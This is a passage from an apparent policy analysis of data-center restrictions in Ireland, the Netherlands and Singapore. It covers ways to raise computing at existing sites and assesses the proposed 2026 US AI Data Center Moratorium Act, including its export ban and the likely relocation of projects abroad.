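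Any data center that connects in the next few years will probably do so under an older contract or application. EirGrid is still using the 2021 direction to process applications from before December 12, 2025, so new openings will not by themselves show that the policy works.

A court could also overturn the policy. On November 17, 2026, the High Court began hearing a challenge by three environmental groups to rules that let data centers rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU denied breaching climate law and argued that its main role was to keep the power supply secure (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). EirGrid has warned applicants that they proceed at their own risk while the case is pending.

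*Re-balancing the digital bargain*, by the law firm Philip Lee, describes the policy as replacing a "moratorium style approach" with a structured regime. Developers do now know what they must provide, but the policy has not restored the pace at which Ireland signed contracts before 2021. The moratorium continues in practice in Dublin, and developers in the west face a slower and more expensive route.

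Developers also face obstacles outside Dublin. An American company chose County Mayo, on the west coast, for a data centre because of the power shortage around Dublin. The project lost its planning permission in September 2026 over climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

A month later, however, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal against a project near Ennis, north of Limerick, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026). The planning authority had approved the project in 2024.

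## More computing from the same megawatts, 2022–2026

An operator who cannot get a new site or a bigger grid connection can still add computing at an existing site. The amount of computing equipment a site can run, and how much work it does, depend on three quantities:

$$\text{computing} = \frac{\text{power drawn}}{\text{PUE}} \times \text{computing per MW of IT power}$$

An operator can get more computing from the same connection by drawing more of the contracted power, using less of it for cooling, or installing chips that do more work per watt. These gains multiply. Suppose an AI site with a 100 MW connection draws 40 MW at a PUE of 1.5. Adding servers until it draws 80 MW doubles the computing, cutting the PUE to 1.25 adds 20%, and moving to a newer generation of AI chips might add 90%. Together, these changes would give the site about 4.6 times as much computing on the same connection.

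An operator can fill a site by putting servers into empty racks (the cabinets that hold them) or by running the existing servers harder. Making a site denser means supplying more power to each rack, which usually requires new cooling and wiring. If the site already uses all its power, denser racks save floor space but do not by themselves add computing.

### Room to fill up

After EirGrid closed Dublin to new connections, Data Center Dynamics' *Ireland's data centers currently only using 25 percent of energy allotted* reported that more than three-quarters of the power allotted to Irish data centers was unused. By 2024, they were drawing about 40% of their contracted power.

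Much of the unused power seems to be for buildings that already exist. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a report for the Irish government, puts installed IT capacity at 1,543 MW in 2024. At a PUE of 1.25, those buildings would need about 1,930 MW at full load, which is most of the roughly 2,400 MVA under contract. KPMG assumes another 300 MW of IT capacity will open by 2030, which would raise the requirement to about 2,300 MW.

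That count is a third higher than the 1,150 MW that KPMG gave for Dublin in early 2025, probably because the two cover different sites. Data centers' average draw in 2024 was about half of their IT capacity by the higher count and almost 70% by the lower one, so finished halls had more spare capacity than the lower count implies. But hyperscale sites, which KPMG defines to include those of large wholesale landlords, hold 88% of the total capacity. A small company could therefore use little of the spare capacity except by renting cloud services.

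Filling these halls also leaves less room on the grid for new ones. In 2023, EirGrid estimated that the system could take another 300 MW of data centers outside Dublin, but only if the contracted sites in the Dublin area stayed within 1.3 GW.

The think tank Leitmotiv analyzed the energy reports that Dutch data centers file under EU rules and found that IT equipment filled only a third of the space and that two-thirds of the connection capacity was unused. However, only 104 of about 160 sites above the reporting threshold had filed, and the missing sites could be much fuller. According to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), sites with 48% of the reported space gave no energy figures.

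By contrast, CBRE found that vacancy in and around Amsterdam fell from 24% to almost 9% in five years. Both findings can be true, because a tenant can rent a hall and leave many of its racks empty. If the total space stayed the same, this drop means customers rented about a fifth more space than before, without making it any denser.

Stijn Grove, director of the Dutch trade association, told Computer Weekly that data centers connect to the grid through two transformers in case one fails, although they could manage with one because they have emergency power. He estimated that steps like this, together with sharing power with other heavy users, could free 1 GW or more. All Dutch data centers combined drew an average of only 581 MW in 2024, so Grove must mean capacity that operators reserve rather than electricity they use.

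Tenants in Singapore could also run more servers in the halls they already rented, because data centers there used well under half of their IT capacity in 2020.

### Less power for cooling

When a site already uses all its available power, the operator can still increase IT power by reducing overheads. With 100 MW of total power, a PUE of 1.5 leaves 100 / 1.5 = 67 MW for computing equipment, and a PUE of 1.25 leaves 80 MW. Lowering the PUE from 1.5 to 1.25 therefore adds 13 MW, or 20%, without a new grid contract. Adding another 13 MW would require a PUE of about 1.07, which few sites could reach.

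The gain may be smaller in practice. A grid connection limits a site's peak power draw, so the PUE on the hottest day determines how much equipment fits. But operators usually publish the annual average. The site also needs enough wiring and backup power for the extra servers.

Average PUE barely improved between 2022 and 2026, falling from 1.55 to 1.52 (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*). With fixed total power, that frees only 2% more for computing. Much of the improvement comes from efficient new buildings. Operators had adopted most of the cheap measures, such as warmer supply air and barriers between hot and cold aisles, by about 2014. Further upgrades at old sites can be expensive or interrupt service.

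Amsterdam had less to gain than the 1.5 example suggests because, according to the trade association, the city already required a PUE of 1.3 at existing sites in 2019. An operator that cut its PUE from 1.3 to the city's later target of 1.16 would have about 12% more IT power.

Singapore's government wants all data centers to reach a PUE of 1.3 or better at full load by about 2034. Data Center Dynamics describes the 300 MW in the government's 2024 roadmap as capacity to be gained by making existing sites more efficient. If the city's 1.4 GW is IT capacity, better cooling alone would free that much only if the average PUE had started at about 1.58, which is plausible in a hot climate. But the 200 MW the government has awarded since then is for new buildings on Jurong Island, so savings at older sites may offset the new buildings' demand without adding any computing at the older sites.

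Running the halls warmer is a cheaper measure. According to Eco-Business' *Singapore IT energy efficiency standard for data centres launched*, each extra degree Celsius can save 2% to 5% of cooling energy. Five degrees would lower a PUE of 1.5 to about 1.4 at best, even if cooling were the site's only overhead.

Liquid cooling can save more energy. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore launches world's first liquid cooling standard for data centres* estimates that it saves more than 30% of a data center's energy use, but warns that tropical heat and humidity can corrode the equipment. At a site with a PUE of 1.5, saving 30% through lower overheads alone would require cutting the PUE to 1.05. The estimate may therefore include the power saved by removing the fans inside servers, which liquid cooling can replace. PUE counts these fans as computing equipment, so removing them saves power without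 improving the PUE.

### More computing per megawatt

Newer AI chips increase computing per megawatt more than better cooling does. Epoch AI's estimates for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor can be used to compare successive groups of buildings.

| Buildings | Operating by | IT capacity added (MW) | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | December 2024 | 50 | 34,000 | 680 |
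| 3 to 6 | January 2026 | 190 | 248,000 | about 1,305 |
| 7 to 10 | October 2026 | 233 | 302,000 | about 1,296 |
| Whole campus | October 2026 | 473 | 584,000 | about 1,235 |

The campus average understates the difference between generations because it includes the first two buildings. The later buildings have about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 1.9 times as many as the first two. If DayOne put equally efficient chips in the first two buildings, the same 50 MW would support about 65,000 H100-equivalents instead of 34,000.

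DayOne added new buildings, so these figures do not come from an upgrade. They are also weak evidence of how much chips have improved, because Epoch AI bases its computing estimates partly on chip efficiency.

The difference is smaller than the long-run trend would suggest. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found the same rate, with the efficiency of leading chips doubling every two years. The campus's assumed chips, the H100 and B300, came out about three years apart, so the trend predicts a factor of 2.7. The estimated factor of 1.9 is equivalent to about 24% a year. But the trend uses 16-bit calculations and the power of the chips alone, while the Nusajaya estimates use 8-bit calculations and all the IT power, including networking.

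Halls full of ordinary servers would not gain as much. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators replace servers about every 41 months, down from 44 in 2023. They attribute the slower replacement in 2023 partly to Intel, whose new processors had not improved enough to justify replacing old ones. Singapore's government helps pay for more efficient equipment, and its 2025 equipment standard aims to cut energy use by at least 30%, according to IMDA's *Green Data Centre (DC) Roadmap*. A 30% cut would allow about 43% more computing if operators used all the saved power for more equipment of the same kind.

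A city with fixed power could not keep up with worldwide growth in AI computing, even if it replaced its chips rapidly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At the 40% rate, a site that replaced all its chips every year would roughly double its computing in two years, while quarterly sales would grow sixfold. The city would therefore lose much of its share of the world's computing even as its own total grew.

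### Why older halls are hard to upgrade

Engineers designed most existing halls for much less power per rack than AI systems need. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 4 to 5 kW was still the most common rack density, as it had been for more than a decade. Only 24% of operators had any racks of 30 kW or more, up from 19% a year earlier. *Cooling the future*, from the Singapore data-center company STT GDC, describes increasing rack density as difficult or impossible at many existing sites. STT GDC has a commercial interest in that description because it sells space in new buildings, but the survey supports it.

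At high densities, air cannot carry the heat away fast enough. In direct-to-chip cooling, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the processors. In immersion cooling, whole servers sit in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. Either system can require new pipes and power distribution, and operators must check whether the floor can bear the weight.

Lost rent can be a bigger financial obstacle than construction when an operator converts a data hall to liquid cooling. STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* estimates that a conversion costs about $2 million per megawatt, compared with at least $11 million for a new liquid-cooled site. It also assumes that ordinary space rents for $180 per kilowatt a month, or $2.16 million per megawatt a year, so an operator whose hall stands empty for a year loses about as much in rent as the conversion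 costs.

In the same model, an operator that has already signed a tenant must charge about 15% more rent for the upgraded space to break even. Without a signed tenant, the increase must be about 28%. STL Partners finds that liquid-cooled space often earns a premium of 20% to 30%, so converting a hall before finding a tenant is risky. A cooling-equipment company supported the article and has an interest in making upgrades look attractive.

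STL Partners expects upgrades to make most sense where demand is strong and power, land or permits are scarce. All three cities fit that description, but scarcity also means few data halls are empty. With colocation vacancy around 1%, a Singapore operator would have had almost nowhere to move customers during the work. Operators can instead wait for a lease to end, which is simpler but slower.

Landlords also have less control over the equipment than cloud companies do. According to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a company that owns both the building and the servers can design them together, while a landlord usually controls only the building and must cool whatever its tenants install.

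New equipment can also be hard to get. Donnellan and colleagues cite long lead times and sharp price increases as reasons to keep old data centers running. In Singapore, the American export rule of November 2026 makes advanced AI chips harder to get for companies based outside the United States. Operators in all three cities also compete with much larger new campuses for chips.

### Documented upgrades in the three cities

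The evidence that operators made existing sites denser is thin. KPMG's *Evolving data centre landscape* describes widespread upgrades of existing data centers to meet demand but gives no figures for Dublin or Amsterdam. Power per rack before and after the work has been published for only one known upgrade in the three cities.

Ready Server upgraded a small data center in Kallang, Singapore, with a system from the local company HyprCool that sprays coolant directly onto the servers, according to Techgoondu's *In Singapore, Ready Server data centre “sprays” coolant to liquid-cool servers* (2026). Each rack can now take up to 30 kW, up from 5 kW, and the PUE has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.1. The site runs ordinary business servers, and the operator kept its standard racks.

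If Ready Server's total power stayed the same, the lower PUE would free 36% more power for servers. Removing the fans cuts the servers' power use by 15%, so computing could rise by about 60% in total, much less than the sixfold increase in power per rack. The rest of the increase in density saves floor space, which Ready Server rents. Ready Server sponsored the article. A PUE of 1.1 is unusually low for the tropics and may apply only to the liquid-cooled racks.

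Firmus has installed its immersion-cooled AI systems at two ST Telemedia data centers in Singapore. It reports a "partial PUE" below 1.02, but this measure leaves out some of a site's overheads, and Firmus gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Singapore's most power-dense data center is Singtel's new 58 MW site at Tuas. It has the country's largest direct-to-chip cooling installation and nearly doubled Singtel's capacity in Singapore to 120 MW, according to Singtel's *Nxera opens multi-tenanted data centre*. Converge Digest's *Nxera opens Singapore's highest power density multi-tenant data centre* gives the site's PUE as 1.25.

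In July 2024, an opposition member of Parliament, He Ting Ru, asked which efficiency advances Singapore companies had made during the pause and whether anyone had used them at scale. In its reply, MCI cited new standards and the buildings planned by the pilot competition's winners, but did not name an upgraded site.

Northern Data's *HPC in Amsterdam* advertises a 6 MW hall that can supply more than 150 kW per rack. At 150 kW each, 40 racks would use all its power. The company lists all 6 MW as available, so the rack density is what customers could install, not what they are running. It gives no earlier density for comparison and does not say whether the hall was converted.

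Switch Datacenters has converted a bank's former backup site in Woerden, south of Amsterdam, into a colocation center. A sales brochure, *Amsterdam 2 Data Center with Tier III Design and AI-Ready Liquid Cooling*, lists three high-density halls and 20 MW of IT capacity by 2030. The brochure gives no earlier capacity or power per rack, so the project may rely more on extra power than on better use of the old supply.

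No operator in Dublin appears to have published comparable figures for an upgrade. Pure DC's *Dublin Ballycoolin (DUB01)* describes a campus for high-density computing, but the campus consists of new buildings, designed to deliver 54 MW. About half of Ireland's installed capacity was idle, so many operators could add servers without rebuilding their halls. Companies that had used up their own power had a stronger reason to upgrade. AWS may have been one of them by 2024, when its customers reported shortages in Dublin.

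## The US freeze proposed in 2026 and how far the three cases apply

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands all let operators put newer equipment into existing data centers, but a bill in the US Congress might prohibit such upgrades. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors. The operative sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) match the Senate's.

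### What the bill would freeze

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines a site of any size as an AI data center if a company develops or runs AI models there "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its use, if its rated or peak power exceeds 20 MW and it can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool individual components with liquid.

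The 20 MW threshold therefore does not exempt smaller AI sites. The bill also counts everything one company controls on adjoining or connected sites as a single site, so it is harder to avoid than the Dutch hyperscale limits. Microsoft's three towers in Amsterdam fall outside the Dutch ban because they cover too little ground, but the US bill would treat them as one 99 MW site.

The power test would cover more than AI data centers. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that cloud and company data centers can have the same features, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025. *Resolved*, a guide for debaters, interprets the definition as excluding ordinary company computing. Purser's reading is closer to the text, because a large site needs only one sufficiently powerful rack to qualify. Donnellan and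 colleagues found that nearly a quarter of operators already had racks of 30 kW or more.

Under the bill, "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. "Proceed" extends the freeze to projects under way, and the bill does not exempt developers who already have permits, grid contracts or half-finished buildings. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a narrower ban on "all new AI data center projects". The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is closer to the bill's text because it includes the expansion of existing sites.

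The bill does not define "upgrading" either. Its definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks", so installing racks in an empty hall or replacing old AI chips with new ones could count as an upgrade. Operators could clearly keep running the servers they have, and replacing a failed server with an identical one is probably a repair, not an upgrade. Regulators or courts would have to decide the cases in between.

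Enforcement could also be difficult. The energy secretary could demand records, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. *Resolved* cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that states and local authorities make most siting decisions. Singapore's government could refuse to lease its land and EirGrid could refuse a grid connection, but the US government has no comparable control over most American sites.

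### What would end the freeze

The freeze has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and ensuring that workers share in the economic gains from AI. The laws would also have to prevent any data center built or upgraded afterward from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies. Each of these data centers would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject it. One of the laws would have to end the freeze explicitly.

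These conditions are stricter than those Singapore and Ireland set when they reopened to new data centers. For example, Ireland lets developers meet its power requirement with a new gas plant, which would probably fail the American climate test.

*Resolved* compares the bill with California's decades-old ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until the federal government has a solution for nuclear waste. The comparison is a fair warning about open-ended conditions, but a later Congress could repeal the freeze before its conditions are met, either with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. State lawmakers have proposed simpler terms. Maine's House of Representatives passed a moratorium on large data centers in April 2026 that would have lasted until November 2027, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*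 (2026).

### The limit on chip exports

The bill would also require the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips, computers, networking gear and storage for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work. The ban would cover exports to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the freeze.

Few if any countries have laws covering all of those subjects, so the ban would initially apply to most of the world. The Commerce Department would have some discretion in deciding which laws are "comparable". Under a strict reading, Microsoft could not ship AI servers from the United States to its Amsterdam towers.

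The export rule that took effect in November 2026 is much milder than the bill, since it requires licenses instead of banning exports and largely exempts American companies, which the bill does not. The bill also covers "reexport" from one foreign country to another, but most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so its effect would depend on how far the Commerce Department extended American jurisdiction over chips made abroad.

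### Slower AI or the same AI elsewhere?

The sponsors of the US bill want less computing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to slow AI until democratic institutions can catch up, and its export ban as a way to stop a global race. Officials in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands were mainly trying to save power and land or to cut emissions, and lost computing was a side effect. Singapore could therefore welcome data centers across the border as a complement to its own, whereas projects moving abroad would defeat much of the purpose of Sanders' bill.

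The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, though both had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. The sponsors address that condition with the export ban, which puts pressure on other governments without needing a treaty.

Critics expect construction to continue abroad. An opinion article in the Washington Times (2026) predicts that investment would go to the Nordic countries and India. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a freeze would hurt American competitiveness and that developers of advanced AI might have to move to places with enough data centers. It adds that demand for data centers was rising before the AI boom and that local communities should decide where to put them.

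Purser expects an American freeze to send projects to countries with weaker environmental standards, where the United States would have less influence over them. Purser cites Singapore as evidence. The regional buildout continued during Singapore's pause, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

Singapore's experience supports only part of this argument. Construction continued nearby, but the pause caused only part of Johor's growth. Purser's evidence shows that a small country could not stop its region from building, but not what would happen if the country with most of the world's AI computing stopped building.

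Purser's stronger objection to the export ban is that, over time, countries that cannot buy American chips have more reason to develop their own, as China has done. The ban could therefore block relocation in its first years but encourage rival chip suppliers if it lasted much longer.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill had little support before the November elections. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that a House committee would soon vote on data-center energy legislation but that a moratorium was not under consideration. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass because the Trump administration wanted faster construction. PolicySoup's page tracking the Senate version, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, lists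 no hearings or amendments.

Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June. A month later, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), he wanted to try federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity bills first and keep a moratorium as a threat. The party's leaders had not endorsed a moratorium. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said in July that they wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

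Democrats then won both chambers by wide margins. Voters backed some form of restriction in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers, according to Edwards's *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (2026). Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

Support has since grown in both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium before Republicans lose their Senate majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). On November 17, two senior House Democrats and two newly elected ones urged Congress to pass the Sanders bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* the next day that Brett Guthrie, the Republican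 who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, remained firmly opposed.

Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Ed Tarnowski of the free-market R Street Institute told Edwards that someone would probably introduce a similar proposal in the new Congress, but that its support was unclear.

Supporters of the freeze would have difficulty passing it even after the Democratic landslide. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, even if every Democrat voted for the freeze, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.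 Hashim thinks moratoria "may even be on the table" but considers safety rules for the most powerful AI models more likely.

Congress also has milder options for data centers. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that need at least 150 MW pay for the grid upgrades they require. The GRID Act, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would keep new sites of 20 MW or more off the public grid and make them supply their own power. That could encourage the kind of islanded data center that the Irish government rejected in 2022.

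State and local restrictions are more likely than a national freeze in the near term. The Cato Institute counted 116 local moratoria by the end of June, and in July New York became the first state to pause new permits. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors after the elections that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US capacity growth. The bank did not say which governments would impose them. If states impose most of them, developers could still build elsewhere in the country, much as they could build in towns near Amsterdam in 2019.

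### How the bill differs from the earlier restrictions

The American bill is broader than any of the earlier restrictions in what it would do to projects under way and to existing sites.

| Restriction | What it covers | Projects under way | New equipment in existing halls | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, 2019 | New building applications and changes of use | Could continue | Allowed | New policies in late 2020 |
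| Singapore, 2019 | New data centers on State land | Could continue | Allowed | Pilot competition in 2022, first awards in 2023 |
| Dublin, 2021 | New grid connections | Could continue if they had signed contracts | Allowed within the contracted power | None in sight |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Sites above both 10 hectares and the 70 MW limit, except in two areas | Could continue with a permit | Allowed | None set |
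| Amsterdam, 2023 | Sites above both 2,000 square meters and 5 MVA | Could continue if they applied early enough and met conditions | Allowed | Possible review in about 2035 |
| US bill | AI work at scale, or sites above 20 MW with powerful racks or liquid cooling | Would stop | Unclear, possibly barred | When Congress passes the required laws or repeals the freeze |

Much of the growth that continued during the earlier restrictions came from projects already under way, which were exempt. The US bill has no such exemption, so a freeze that followed its text would stop new openings almost at once, instead of slowing them three to five years later.

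The lack of an exemption would also change how developers behaved before the freeze. Operators in Singapore rushed to secure land shortly before the pause, and those plots kept their value. American developers would gain nothing from an early permit or grid contract, because they would have to finish their buildings and install the servers before the bill became law.

Stopping half-finished projects would expose the government to lawsuits. *Resolved* notes that in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a temporary building moratorium does not automatically require the government to compensate landowners, but signaled particular skepticism toward moratoria lasting more than a year. Sanders's freeze could easily last longer. The three countries largely avoided this problem by letting signed projects continue, so their experience offers little guidance on whether US courts would uphold the freeze.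 A future Congress might add an exemption to reduce this risk, which would make the American freeze much more like Singapore's.

The earlier cases are a better guide to what happens after a freeze ends. In Singapore's pilot competition, the first winner to give an opening date expects to open three and a half years after its award. American developers with half-finished buildings could resume faster, but new projects would have to go through planning, grid connection and construction under much stricter rules. A two-year freeze could therefore reduce openings for four or five years.

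Amsterdam is a weaker guide to the effects of a US freeze because its full grid would have delayed new projects even without a moratorium. Power is short in parts of the United States too, but developers are still getting large amounts of it. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline, which counted a record of nearly 6 GW of new data centers in 2025 and found that developers who had secured power and equipment early were opening sites quickly. A freeze would block many projects that could otherwise go ahead.

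Small customers would probably feel the shortage first, as they did in Singapore. *Resolved* predicts that scarce computing would go to whoever can pay most. The big cloud companies would lose their unfinished projects under the American bill, but they own much of the existing capacity and could raise its price.

### How much could move abroad?

Market size is the best reason to expect less relocation from the United States. If Singapore lost about 600 MW to its pause, that is roughly 2% of the 26.5 GW that Cushman & Wakefield counted in the Asia-Pacific pipeline in mid-2026. Neighboring markets could easily absorb that.

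CBRE counted 6 GW under construction in North America's main markets at the end of 2025, according to the Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). That is about 1.7 times the existing capacity of Singapore, Ireland and Amsterdam combined. Moving half of it abroad would require 3 GW, nearly three times what Johor has in operation after six years of rapid growth. Purser cites a projection that the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, but that increase of 2.3 GW would be too small and presumably already has customers.

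The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If new capacity is split between countries in the same way, the rest of the world would have to double its construction to take on a third of the American projects. American projects also move faster. The Carnegie Endowment lists permitting among the obstacles in other countries.

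However, the type of work might allow a larger share of blocked American projects to move, even if fewer places were ready to take them. Banks and trading firms wanted to be in Amsterdam or Singapore because they needed the networks there and fast responses. Training an AI model requires enormous computing power but no nearby users, so companies can do it wherever they find electricity and chips. DayOne's campus in Johor shows how quickly a new location can start to host large-scale AI computing.

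However, much American computing would stay in the United States. Companies also use AI chips to answer users' requests, and some of that work needs to be close to the users. *Resolved* adds that data laws and national security would keep some work in the country.

Foreign sites have their own risks. *Resolved* names the Gulf as the main destination, with electricity at 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi. But the Washington Examiner opinion article *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs* points out that a data center was among the first targets in the war with Iran, and argues that most of the buildout must therefore stay in the United States.

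A national freeze would also stop developers from building in the next county or state, the easiest way around a local freeze. Developers shut out of Amsterdam could build in Almere, and in Ireland a few could build outside Dublin. American developers could only go abroad, like those in Singapore, but most would have no foreign site as close as Johor, which is half an hour from Singapore. Mexico and Canada are close to some American markets, but moving there would still mean new permits, power contracts and construction.

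Some developers would try to stay in the country by using other buildings. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* includes a headline about an Nvidia plan to respond to the backlash against data centers by converting old telephone buildings. The bill would probably block this, because a converted building used for AI at scale is a new AI data center. Singapore likewise stopped operators from converting ordinary industrial buildings on State land.

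The export ban is the biggest obstacle to relocation, and none of the three countries had one. Their restrictions did not affect the world's supply of chips. A company that could not install a server in Dublin could install it in Frankfurt or Zaragoza, so the local loss did not necessarily reduce computing capacity worldwide. Under the US export ban, a company that could not use its chips at home would also struggle to send them abroad. Data centers in space would avoid the construction freeze, but Google plans only two prototype satellites by early 2027, and its researchers expect costs to become competitive in the mid-2030s at the earliest.

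If Congress passed the freeze without the export ban, Singapore and Johor would be a useful but small precedent. With the ban, the measure would restrict both buildings and chips, and the three cases provide almost no evidence about the effects of that combination.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which of these differences matters most. All its inputs are invented. Suppose a country has 100 units of live capacity and computing of 100 at the start. Another 40 units are under way, and a freeze would block a further 60. Computing per megawatt rises 30% a year for three years, and operators re-equip all their halls with the newest chips by the end. Without a freeze, computing would reach

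$$(100 + 40 + 60) \times 1.3^3 \approx 439$$

The table compares this with several versions of a freeze. New buildings open with the newest chips in every version, including those abroad.

| Version | Computing in the country | Computing moved abroad | Total | Share of the no-freeze total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 439 | 0 | 439 | 100% |
| New projects blocked, pipeline exempt | 308 | 0 | 308 | 70% |
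| Same, and half the blocked projects move | 308 | 66 | 373 | 85% |
| Pipeline also blocked | 220 | 0 | 220 | 50% |
| Pipeline exempt, but no upgrades | 188 | 0 | 188 | 43% |
| Pipeline blocked and no upgrades | 100 | 0 | 100 | 23% |
| Same, and half the blocked projects move | 100 | 110 | 210 | 48% |

The third row appears to be off by one because of rounding. In that row, relocation makes up half the worldwide loss but none of the loss in the country.

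Once a freeze blocks new projects, the rule on upgrades has the largest effect on computing. Banning upgrades reduces computing by 120 units, compared with 88 for blocking the pipeline. Moving half of the original 60 blocked units abroad recovers 66 units of computing.

Upgrades rank above the pipeline only if better chips raise computing per megawatt by more than about 19% a year. Both rates based on Epoch AI's figures, about 24% and 40% a year, are above that, so the ranking holds for AI halls. It may not hold for halls of ordinary servers, which improve more slowly.

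If operators can upgrade freely, by contrast, the rate of improvement does not change the percentage lost. It multiplies the totals with and without the freeze equally, so blocking 60 of 200 units always means a 30% loss.

The three cases support some inputs better than others. If one unit is 10 MW, the capacity figures happen to resemble Singapore's, including the rough estimate of capacity lost to its pause. Ireland had a larger reserve of unused contracts. Amsterdam's pause may have blocked almost no capacity for several years.

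For the United States, 60 blocked units is probably far too low an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would more than triple during a one-year freeze. Both better chips and larger sites contribute to this growth. If a freeze blocked 200 units instead of 60, with the pipeline still exempt, the loss would rise from 30% to 59%.

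Lists of planned projects would exaggerate the loss. According to the Uptime Institute, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 74 GW of additions to the US pipeline in the second half of 2025. That is more than 12 times what CBRE counted under construction in the main markets. *Resolved* cites a former Google engineer who estimates that speculative requests for grid connections outnumber real data centers by five to ten times. It also mentions a study from Australia, which found that about six of every seven megawatts requested there were not real demand.

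The assumption that operators re-equip every hall in three years is optimistic, because many older halls would first need expensive conversion. Banning upgrades would therefore prevent less growth in compute capacity in older halls than in the example, but could prevent nearly as much in recent AI campuses, which already have the power and cooling for dense racks.

The share of blocked projects that relocate is the input with the least evidence. Nobody has measured it for Singapore, Dublin or Amsterdam, so the example's 50% is a guess even for a city. A share that high is unlikely for the whole United States in the first three years because too few sites abroad are ready, and the export ban could reduce the share to nearly zero.
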